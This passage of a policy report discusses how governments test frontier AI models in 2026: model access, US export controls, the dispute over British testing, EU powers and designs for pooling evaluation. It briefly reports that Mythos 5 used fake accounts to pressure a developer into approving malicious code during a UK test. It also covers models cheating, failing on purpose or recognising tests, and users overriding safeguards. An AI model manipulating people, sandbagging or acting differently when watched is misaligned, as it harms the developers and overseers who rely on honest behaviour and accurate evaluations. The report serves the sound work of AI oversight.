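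Kenya could, for example, run its own ten fraud tasks on an open-weight model, and Singapore could check a sample of the results. This would also show whether Kenya's institute can run a test competently, which its work so far cannot show.

### The US centre in 2026

The US centre has national government funding and ran models in the first joint test, but in 2026 it lost much of its control over what it could publish.

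In April the centre's director was hired and fired within days. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that the next director resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of the centre, which still had no permanent leader in November.

By June the administration had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. NIST still released a draft framework for designing evaluations that month. Other countries can still read American advice on how to test models, but not the centre's latest findings about them.

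Control also moved towards the White House. Around April, the commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises reporting by the news site The Information. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two people. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

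Outsiders cannot easily see how the administration uses the centre's work. The centre has a role in a voluntary framework for testing models before release. The administration declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. This second view is reasonable, because a test is of little use if nobody with power reads the results. The Federation of American Scientists also wanted the director of the enlarged centre it proposed to advise the president directly, but its proposal would have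 put that role into law, along with annual reports to Congress and an independent review after three years. The present arrangement is informal and has yet to bring in more money, although Congress may still provide some.

The evidence for political interference is weak. Much of it comes from anonymous officials, and none of it shows that anyone changed a finding. It is also normal for these institutes to be part of a government, and the British one is part of a ministry. Other US safety agencies publish their results under political leadership. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, publishes its crash-test data.

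### Relying on one hub

A country that had relied on the US centre's public reports would have lost them within a few months, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the centre's tests. The centre might still share results privately with allied governments, but other countries would have to do without them. Even an ally might find it hard to justify a public decision with a report it could not disclose.

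Selective publication would be harder to notice than silence. Suppose a hub tests ten models and finds three dangerous, but its government lets it publish only the seven reassuring reports. Each report is accurate, but a reader abroad sees only good results. A proficiency test would not reveal the problem, because the hub's technical work is sound. A shared protocol would reveal it only if the hub had to announce every test beforehand and account for each one afterwards.

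The same risk would exist if the hub were British. The UK institute has more money and still publishes regularly, but a new government could cut its budget or restrict what it says. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from both commercial and political influence, and a government body can never be fully free from political influence. Other countries would have a better chance of noticing a missing report if a second institute, answerable to a different government, had tested the same models.

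## Who has been given models to test

A second institute can notice what the first left out only if it can test the same models. The companies that own the most capable closed models decide who sees them early, and they have mostly chosen the British and American institutes. In September 2026, news broke that the White House had asked two of these companies to keep new models from Britain until US officials had reviewed them.

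### Four levels of access

Access can mean anything from an ordinary customer account to a copy of the model itself.

| Level | What a tester can find out | What a tester may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What users can get the model to do, and how well its safeguards resist attack | Abilities that the safeguards block |
| Version without safeguards | The most the model can do in a dangerous field | Whether the released product would stop a real attacker |
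| Visible reasoning | Signs of cheating, deliberate failure or awareness of a test | Anything the model does not write down |
| Internal weights | How the model behaves after retraining, and what happens inside it as it answers | The filters and monitors around the released product |

Anthropic's 2026 models show how much the first two levels differ. In June the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and kept Claude Mythos 5 for approved organisations. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the two are identical except that Fable 5 does not respond to prompts about security, biology or chemistry and gives weaker answers about building advanced AI. A tester with a customer account could check whether people can get round these blocks. But if Fable 5 failed a hacking test, the tester would not know whether the model lacked the skill or the safeguards had blocked its response. AWS (2026) describes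 the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in much the same way.

Customers also cannot read the raw reasoning of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although they can adjust how much the models reason, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5 AI Models*. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during a British evaluation, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute agreed that it was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models' training may have improved, or they may have recognised the test. Testers want to read the models' reasoning because it could help to settle such questions.

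A tester who can examine a model's internal workings depends less on what the model writes. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed the internal activity it associated with test awareness in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests. An outside institute could repeat this on a closed model only if the company shared the weights or provided special tools.

The version of a model that testers get also matters. Claude Mythos Preview failed the UK institute's industrial simulation in April, but when the institute later tested the version Anthropic had shipped to its partners, that version completed it. The source is Anthropic's Logan Graham, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*. A country that relied on the April result would have underestimated the model that organisations were using.

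### From promises to signed agreements

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that their models would be tested before release. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* pointed out that the companies already did this. The promise also didn't specify what the tests would involve or who would do them. Leading companies went further at the Bletchley summit that November, but Politico reported the following April that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute anything close to pre-release access.

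Britain and the US signed a memorandum that same month. Their institutes agreed to develop tests together, exchange staff and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model. Only the companies could give the institutes unreleased models to test. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US institute to provide major new models before and after release. By the end of the year, the two institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. No other member of the Network appears to have joined such a test.

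The UK institute's access became quite deep. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had let the institute work with unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of an internal safety monitor. In return, the institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Free work by scarce experts is probably one reason companies cooperate when no law requires it, and a less experienced institute would have less to offer them.

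In May 2026 the US centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release, further assessments afterwards, and research. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump adm to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (Rozen, Acharya and Shakil) reports that the details of the new agreements later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Another government would need those details to judge how far to rely on an American result, since a test through the public interface could miss what a test without safeguards would find.

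### Washington begins to control early access

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, developers could give the US government a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help to choose. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

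The order does not mention foreign governments. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump signs executive order establishing AI cybersecurity and frontier model framework* notes that it also leaves "other trusted partners" undefined. The UK institute might or might not be one. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reads the order as giving the US government an exclusive preview. An ally could still test a model before its public release, but it would have less time, and the UK institute's fullest tests take several weeks.

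Ten days later the Commerce Department used a much stronger tool, export control law. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company shared Fable 5 or Mythos 5 with any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. On its face, the letter also covered British government testers. The department cited reports that users could override Fable 5's safeguards, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality that quickly, so it shut both models down, as the law firm Spencer Fane recounts. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

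Later in June, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request before a launch. OpenAI agreed but said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. That month CNBC reported, from two unnamed sources, that the companies now needed government approval for the lists of partners who could use their restricted models. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

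The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank firmly opposes the administration and cannot know OpenAI's motives, but the order of events makes its argument plausible. The framework was reportedly complete in early August, but the administration has not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says it is unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

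### The dispute over British testing

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 at the start of September. It offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations and did not submit it to the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic wrote that it was working with the US government to extend access to more "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible". The British government said only that the institute was still collaborating closely with companies, including Anthropic. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models.

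Yet the institute tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week. OpenAI rates Astra's cyber capability as "critical", so danger alone cannot explain why British testers received this model and not the other.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until the US had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

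The official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. This makes some sense, because a model that is good at finding software flaws could find them in American government networks, and a head start would give the US time to fix them. It is less clear how much risk a small team of British officials would add. The official also said the policy existed "because they're American companies" and applied to every new frontier model. The British test of Astra is consistent with this policy only if US officials had reviewed Astra first, which is possible.

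A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, and Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Neither company confirmed the report; Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, as did OpenAI to Bloomberg. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied. The evidence about OpenAI's conduct is weaker. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get either company's new models, but neither company answered Kelly's questions, and it has not been publicly established that OpenAI withheld anything.

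The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises the Telegraph as saying that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied behind the scenes and that the institute had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The companies and Trump's representatives did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

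The two newspaper reports are 17 days apart, but the restriction may have lasted longer. Butcher writes that the White House's instruction prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. If so, Britain's exclusion lasted about 40 days. Anthropic has not confirmed this explanation. There is also no public sign yet that the institute has tested Mythos 5.1, so other countries may still lack a British result for one of the models most relevant to their cyber defences.

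### What other countries received

Some organisations outside the US and Britain did get restricted models. In early June, Anthropic's Project Glasswing had about 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. These partners use the models to find and fix security flaws. This work protects software, such as a bank's, but it is different from letting a government institute measure how dangerous a model is and share its findings.

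In May, European governments were seeking access to models like Mythos for their own security tests, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). Canada's finance minister said Mythos deserved the attention of every finance minister. Anthropic signed memorandums on AI safety with Japan's institute in October 2025 and with the Australian government in 2026. In both, the parties expect to cooperate on evaluation, but a memorandum of this kind does not entitle an institute to access any particular model.

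No public report appears to name the EU's AI Office, or a government institute in Japan, Singapore, Canada, Australia or India, as having tested one of the restricted 2026 models before its release. Some may have done so without it being reported, since institutes often keep such work confidential. Whether they get access now depends on the US government as well as on the companies. In India, Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* treats the US order as a matter of "AI sovereignty".

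All this evidence comes from a handful of episodes, nearly all in 2026, under one US administration. They show that access can disappear within hours and that even a close ally with a well-funded institute can lose it. They do not show how often this happens, because routine tests, unlike refusals, do not make news. By December 2025 the UK institute had tested more than 30 models, mostly without any public dispute. The October reversal can be read two ways: Britain recovered its access quickly, which suggests that the arrangement is resilient, but it needed a minister's private lobbying to do so, and Kenya could hardly count on the same response.

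### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office a legal right to test models, even if a company does not volunteer access. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, through the AI Office, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before the rules applied have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

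The Commission can first demand documents under Article 91, including the developer's own test results. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the model's software interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights or a version without safeguards, so a developer might contest a demand for either. The Commission can later order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

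The Commission does not appear to have announced any use of its Article 92 power. Four months is a short time, and the threat of a formal demand may be enough to make companies cooperate. Developers that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice also agreed to send the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model around the time of its release. These reports are useful, but they are mainly the companies' accounts of their own tests.

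Testers have received models before release under the British arrangement, while the EU's powers apply mainly to models on the European market. A model offered only to US organisations, as Mythos 5.1 was, might fall outside those powers. The Commission could perhaps argue that Fable 5.1, which is generally available, is the same underlying model. If the Commerce Department sent another letter like the one in June, a company might also have to choose between breaking US export rules and refusing a European demand.

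Countries outside the EU would not automatically benefit from a test by the European Commission. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information it obtains, so a country such as Kenya might see the test's conclusion but not the transcripts needed to check it.

### Testing without handing over the model

Three technical arrangements could let more institutes do serious tests without receiving a copy of a closed model.

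With secure remote testing, the developer keeps the model on its own computers and gives the institute a protected connection. The institute can get much more access this way than a customer has, including a version without safeguards, the model's full reasoning, or tools to retrain the model and inspect its internal activity. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need this deeper access and that developers can provide much of it while keeping the weights on their premises. A small institute would also avoid the cost of a facility secure enough to store the weights.

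The developer could still log the test questions, supply a different version from the one it later sells, or end the connection. Remote access also doesn't resolve a government's objection to who is using the model. Users were already reaching Fable 5 remotely when the June letter arrived.

Alternatively, the institute can send its test to the company that hosts the model, which runs the tasks and grading software and returns the results. They can run the test in a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot look into. This stops the developer from reading the questions and the institute from copying the model. The enclave can also produce a signed record of which software and model it ran. If Britain published the model's digital fingerprint from that record, Kenya could ask the developer for proof that the model now on sale was the one Britain had tested.

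This arrangement works best for fixed sets of questions. An expert who notices something odd cannot easily change the prompts halfway through, and a simulated corporate network is much harder to package than a list of questions. Transcripts revealed the faulty test environments in the Network's hacking tests, so the institute needs those too. But returning them in full weakens the secrecy that attracted the developer.

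An institute can test open-weight models without permission. It can remove the safeguards, read the full reasoning, examine the internal workings and publish everything that is safe to publish. It can therefore practise every kind of test in the table at the start of this section, except those that depend on a company's own filters and monitors. It could also use the results to show a developer that it is competent to test a closed model.

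However, open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the average gap at about three months in October 2025, while the UK institute put it at four to eight months that December. The estimate depends on the tests used, and the gap may be larger for skills that public benchmarks measure badly. Models have improved at hacking so quickly that even a six-month gap matters, because an institute that worked only with open models would find new dangers months after they appeared in closed ones.

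That delay is tolerable for some purposes. If Britain finds that a closed model can take over a small corporate network, a freely downloadable one will probably be able to do so within a year. Kenya could treat the British result as a warning, start protecting its banks, and repeat the test once a comparable open model is available.

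## Arguments for spreading, pooling or concentrating evaluation

If Kenya treats British results as a warning and later repeats the tests on open-weight models, Britain still does the hardest work. Governments could divide that work in other ways. Most proposals since 2023 fit one of five designs, which differ mainly in who gets access to unreleased models and whose reports other countries have to trust.

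Arguments about design are evidence of what could work if governments adopted it, but not of what governments will do. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) wanted governments to agree on the structure of a new international body within six months of a global summit. Britain hosted such a summit in November 2023, but the body still does not exist.

### Five designs

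The most dispersed design would give many countries a full institute, with its own experts, computers and access to models. In late 2023 Anthropic called on governments to invest in their own ability to measure AI. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) also encouraged them to build national research clouds, where academics and officials could use shared computing to study and test frontier models. The best argument for this design is that a government with its own institute does not have to take the word of a company or an ally. It can also test for threats that only its own security services know about. Neither document specifies how many countries should do this, and most cannot at present because there are too few experts.

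Countries could instead specialise and accept each other's results. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief published at Oxford, applies this idea to the EU's AI Office and the UK institute. It sorts their shared tasks into those to do jointly, those to coordinate, those that only require sharing information, and those to keep separate. The two bodies would agree on who evaluates which systems and recognise each other's results. Britain might lead research on new methods and the most advanced capabilities, while the AI Office worked on standard frameworks and their use in regulation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) similarly suggests that one institute could concentrate on how models work internally and another on whether they help people with dangerous biology. This would be more efficient than each institute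 spending a little on everything. However, *Looking Ahead* mentions mutual recognition only in a table and does not say how either body would check the other's competence.

Some tests need classified knowledge, and Anthropic pointed out in 2024 that only certain governments can run those effectively. That favours a few hubs with cleared staff and secure buildings, whose findings other countries would use. In an opinion article for the think tank CEPA in mid-2026, Marta Granados Hernández argues that London is the best place to get an independent assessment of the next alarming model. She cites the UK institute's talent, its agreements with leading companies and the respect it has in Washington and Brussels. But Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told her he doubted that any single evaluator could set global standards. He also called the institute's partnership with the US government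 "very robust". Not long afterwards, the White House reportedly asked companies to keep new models from the institute.

Brundage and colleagues prefer a system in which private organizations do most of the auditing. Audits would cover a company's security, decision-making and internal use of its models, which a test of one model leaves out. Governments would set minimum requirements for auditors, accredit or supervise them, and punish negligence. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep specialists, and that private auditing prevents any one institution from controlling all oversight of AI. They acknowledge that auditors missed catastrophic problems at Enron and Wirecard, and that dependence on a few large clients contributes to such failures. That dependence is a serious problem for their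 design, because there are only a handful of frontier developers to audit.

The last design is an international body, which could take several forms. Trager and colleagues propose an organisation that certifies countries, not companies. National regulators would oversee developers, and the organisation would check whether each country's oversight met a common standard. Other countries could refuse to import products that use AI from an uncertified country, or refuse to sell that country advanced chips. Aviation has a similar system, in which a UN agency audits national regulators and the US can bar airlines based in countries that fall short. Belfield proposes a body that would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency and grow out of the Network. It would monitor companies and data centres directly, and might eventually send its own inspectors.

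*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes bringing evaluators, developers and governments into one organisation. It would certify evaluators for particular risks, decide who tests each frontier model, and warn everyone quickly when a test revealed a new danger. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that Trager's organisation would need agreed standards before it could certify anyone, and that a consortium could produce those standards. A developer could also deal with one organisation while several evaluators examined its model. But Anthropic warned in 2024 that industry-led consortia may favour rules that only large companies can afford. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest excluding members with a conflict of interest from decisions, which would help if members could agree on who had a conflict.

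### Different methods and comparable results

Gruetzemacher and colleagues call diversity and redundancy the most powerful tools for making evaluations reliable while the science is uncertain. An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much redundancy depends on diversity. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw and each tester has a 50% chance of finding it. If three testers work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is

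1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

or 87.5%. If all three run the same test in the same way, they will nearly always find the flaw together or miss it together. The chance then stays close to 50%, with a small gain because models behave slightly differently on each run.

The result therefore depends mostly on the assumption that testers are independent, and working in separate offices does not guarantee that. Suppose half of all flaws are easy to find and half are hard, and each tester finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each still finds half of all flaws, but three testers together find 99.9% of the easy flaws and only 27% of the hard ones, or 63.5% overall. Testers who read the same papers and use the same software probably have trouble finding the same flaws.

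Two specialists could find more flaws than three independent generalists. If one institute finds 90% of biological flaws and another finds 90% of cyber flaws, they can divide the work and find 90% of both. But this arrangement depends on each specialist. If the biology institute lost access to new models and the cyber institute could find only 10% of biological flaws, most biological flaws would go unnoticed.

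More testers also produce more false alarms. If each tester wrongly flags 10% of safe models, 27% of safe models will be flagged by at least one of three independent testers. Somebody then has to decide who is right, which is difficult if the testers measured different things. CEPA's article warns of a patchwork of competing standards for this reason. The highest level of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe requires several teams "with no shared dependencies", which might make their findings hard to compare.

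Institutes can reduce this conflict by agreeing on what to investigate and how to report the results, while using different methods. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest consistent measures and regular meetings to discuss results. They also suggest that both institutes interpret the same evaluation separately where methods are uncertain. This provides a second opinion with fairly little extra work, since the second institute does not need to run the model. It would not help if the first institute's test failed to bring out the flaw.

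### Independence and secrecy

A tester can hardly be independent without seeing sensitive material for itself. But each new group that receives such material gives attackers another target, as Thurnherr and colleagues warn. A second illustrative calculation shows how the risk accumulates. If ten sites each have a 2% chance of a leak in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

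1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.18

or about 18%. Over five years it is 64%, compared with about 10% for a single site.

The table combines the two calculations, assuming that every tester is independent and has its own site.

| Testers | Chance that at least one finds the flaw | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 75% | 4% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 6% |
| 5 | 97% | 10% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 18% |

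The third tester adds 12.5 percentage points to the chance of finding the flaw and about 2 points to the yearly risk of a leak. The tenth adds only 0.1 points to the chance of finding the flaw but almost 2 points to the risk of a leak. On these assumptions, a few testers are much better than one, but there is little reason to have ten.

The leak figure depends on how secure each site is, and new institutes would probably be less secure than established ones. If two sites have a 2% risk and the other eight have 5%, the chance of at least one leak in a year doubles to 36%. The calculation also assumes that sites leak independently. But if all the sites shared one weakness and had no others, they would tend to leak in the same years, and the chance of any leak would be closer to 2%.

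What each site holds matters even more, and governments can control it. If only two of the ten store unreleased models and the rest work on open-weight ones, the yearly chance that any site leaks an unreleased model is 4%. The calculation also treats all leaks as equally bad, although a stolen model could do far more harm than a stolen set of test questions. It also leaves out the risk that the model could leak from the developer's own computers, which exists even if no government tests it.

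Trager and colleagues would limit the spread of secrets by having national regulators deal with the companies in their own countries. They worry that some states might use an international monitoring body to get hold of frontier technology. But most countries have no frontier developer, so they would have to trust the regulators of the few that do. The certifying organisation could tell Kenya that the American regulatory system met the standard, but Kenya would still have no independent assessment of a particular American model.

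Gruetzemacher and colleagues answer the argument from secrecy by noting that states already let international inspectors into sensitive nuclear facilities. Contracts can also give evaluators access while limiting what they disclose. Under the policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, evaluators would have to keep technical secrets and match their security to their access, but would otherwise be largely free to publish their concerns. Anthropic is one of the companies they would evaluate, so its willingness to accept such publication is encouraging. However, the framework is a proposal for legislation, and a government could still classify the findings.

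### A second opinion and the burden on developers

Developers have reason to dislike duplicate tests. Belfield expects them to object to providing the same information repeatedly, arranging access differently for each institute, and going through many evaluations that produce the same evidence. Trager and colleagues note that the international certification systems for electrical equipment forbid participating countries from repeating each other's tests. A similar rule for AI would save developers a lot of trouble, but it would also prevent the second opinion that makes redundancy useful.

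Cost is a weak objection to repeated audits of the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate that the simplest audit they propose would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that the next level up might cost $1 million or more. If ten countries each ordered the simplest audit of the same developer, the total would be $3 million to $6 million. Belfield expected the cost of training a single frontier model to reach billions of dollars. Smaller companies would find repeated audits much harder to afford, but a law can exempt them. Anthropic's 2026 framework would cover only developers that use very large amounts of computing power and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research.

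A better objection is that many separate evaluations could delay a release. Ten evaluations of three weeks each would take 30 weeks if they ran one after another. They could run at the same time, but then ten teams would be asking the same engineers for help just before the release. Preparing one set of documents and one secure connection for all approved testers would be easier for the developer. Two or three institutes could then test the model before release, and the others afterwards.

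Gruetzemacher and colleagues think evaluators waste scarce expertise when they duplicate each other's work by accident, but they consider coordinated checks of important results essential. A second test is most valuable when the first result is surprising or when a government is about to base a major decision on it. Routine results need fewer repeats, although somebody should still recheck a random sample, because a tester that has become careless will not produce surprising results that prompt a check.

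### Local knowledge and scarce experts

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also want evaluators from many regions. They argue that culture affects which risks people worry about, how they test and how much risk they accept. They cite a study of 213 national AI strategy documents from 54 countries that found wide differences. They were also concerned that evaluators in 2023 were too close to the companies. Of the six outside organisations they listed that September, they credited only RAND with a strong record of objective research. The field has grown since, but people who can evaluate frontier models still often know the people who build them.

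The scarcity of specialists is an argument for concentrating evaluation in a few institutes. If 30 specialists in biological weapons were willing to work for AI institutes, ten institutes would get three each, probably too few to design tests, run them and check the results. Two institutes with 15 each could do all of this and could still reach different conclusions. Private auditors would also be trying to hire the same specialists.

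These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern people with different skills. Recognising a convincing mobile-payment scam in Kiswahili requires no knowledge of virology, and many more people can do it in Kenya than in Britain. Countries can therefore spread the work on languages and local risks while pooling the work that needs rare experts.

The two kinds of work sometimes overlap. A model might refuse to explain in English how to grow a dangerous virus but explain it in Kiswahili. To test this, a hub would need Kenyan translators, and Kenya would need the hub's specialists to judge the answers. The translators could start with harmless requests that the model has been trained to refuse in the same way, so only a few people would need security clearance to work on the dangerous ones.

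### Who chooses the tester

If a developer can choose among several evaluators, it may look for the easiest one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe how this could happen under a law that required approval from any one accredited evaluator. The least demanding evaluators would attract the most customers, because their approval would satisfy the law as well as anyone else's. These evaluators would then find fewer problems, which would make thorough testing look unnecessary and weaken testing further.

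Who controls publication can greatly change the chance that the public learns of a flaw. In the first calculation, three independent testers had an 87.5% chance of exposing the flaw, provided that a finding by any one of them became public. If the developer instead hires all three and publishes only the most favourable report, the public learns of the flaw only if all three find it, and the chance of that is 0.5³, or 12.5%. A single tester who controlled their own report would have a 50% chance of exposing it.

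Mutual recognition could create the same problem between countries. If every member had to accept every other member's results, a developer would need to satisfy only the most lenient institute. Agreeing in advance who evaluates which systems, as Thurnherr and colleagues suggest, would prevent this as long as the developer had no say in the allocation. Governments may also compete to be lenient. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that a country with weak rules can attract AI companies and keep much of the benefit, while the harm falls largely on others.

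Trager and colleagues propose trade restrictions to remove the advantage of being lenient, since a lenient country would lose access to foreign markets. Countries would have to enforce these restrictions to stay certified, so any that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk their own status. This might work well against a small country that wanted to become a haven for AI companies. It seems less likely to work against the US, because few governments would cut their economies off from American AI over a failed inspection.

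In its 2026 framework, Anthropic suggests that governments rate private evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning. A government could then randomly assign highly rated evaluators to developers in high-stakes cases. A common fund could pay the evaluators, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment. Brundage and colleagues would ban payment by the audited company at their two highest levels of assurance, but neither level is feasible yet. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would have the consortium assign evaluators and set their prices, which might require an exemption from competition law. They also consider hiding the evaluators' identities from developers, but concede that this may be unrealistic in such a small field.

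With a single hub, developers could not look for an easier tester. But if the hub were lenient, perhaps because its government wanted to attract AI companies, other countries would have no other tester to compare it with. As long as testing is voluntary, a developer can avoid a strict tester under any of these designs by not submitting its model.

### Where a small country could start

A small country could begin by checking public reports from companies and foreign institutes. It would need a few good analysts but no one's permission. Under Anthropic's 2026 framework, an evaluator should ask whether a company's risk report gives enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, whether its redactions are justified, and whether its conclusion about the level of risk is right. Officials could ask the same questions about any public report. They would not see the redacted parts, but they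 could tell their government which claims had supporting evidence and send the remaining questions to the company or institute that published the report.

Testing in the country's own languages would be a good next step. It can use open-weight models and products already on sale, and foreign institutes are unlikely to do it well. It also gives a small institute something to trade for information about tests it cannot run. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes share tools and incident reports, and jointly pay for researchers to spend time in each other's offices. These visits may help a new institute more than a large computing budget would, because elicitation is easier to learn from people who are good at it.

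The institute could then join comparisons on open-weight models, running the tasks itself before seeing anyone else's results. A poor first result would be embarrassing, but it would show the institute what to fix before anyone relied on its work.

A country should probably wait to specialise until other countries have some reason to trust its results. It should also choose a subject that matters abroad. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that dividing the work is a bad deal for a country if its partner's results apply only in the partner's own country. Kenya might specialise in mobile payment fraud, because the findings would interest every country where people bank by phone. In return, it could ask other countries to promise in writing to share their results in fields such as biology, with enough detail to check them.

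Some countries will be too small even for this. They could share an institute with their neighbours, or use an international service like the one Trager and colleagues propose, which would monitor companies on behalf of governments that lack the staff. They can also use their position as customers, since Brundage and colleagues want governments that buy AI systems to require audits of frontier developers. One small buyer has little influence over a frontier developer, but several could write the same requirement into their contracts and share the work of reading the audits.
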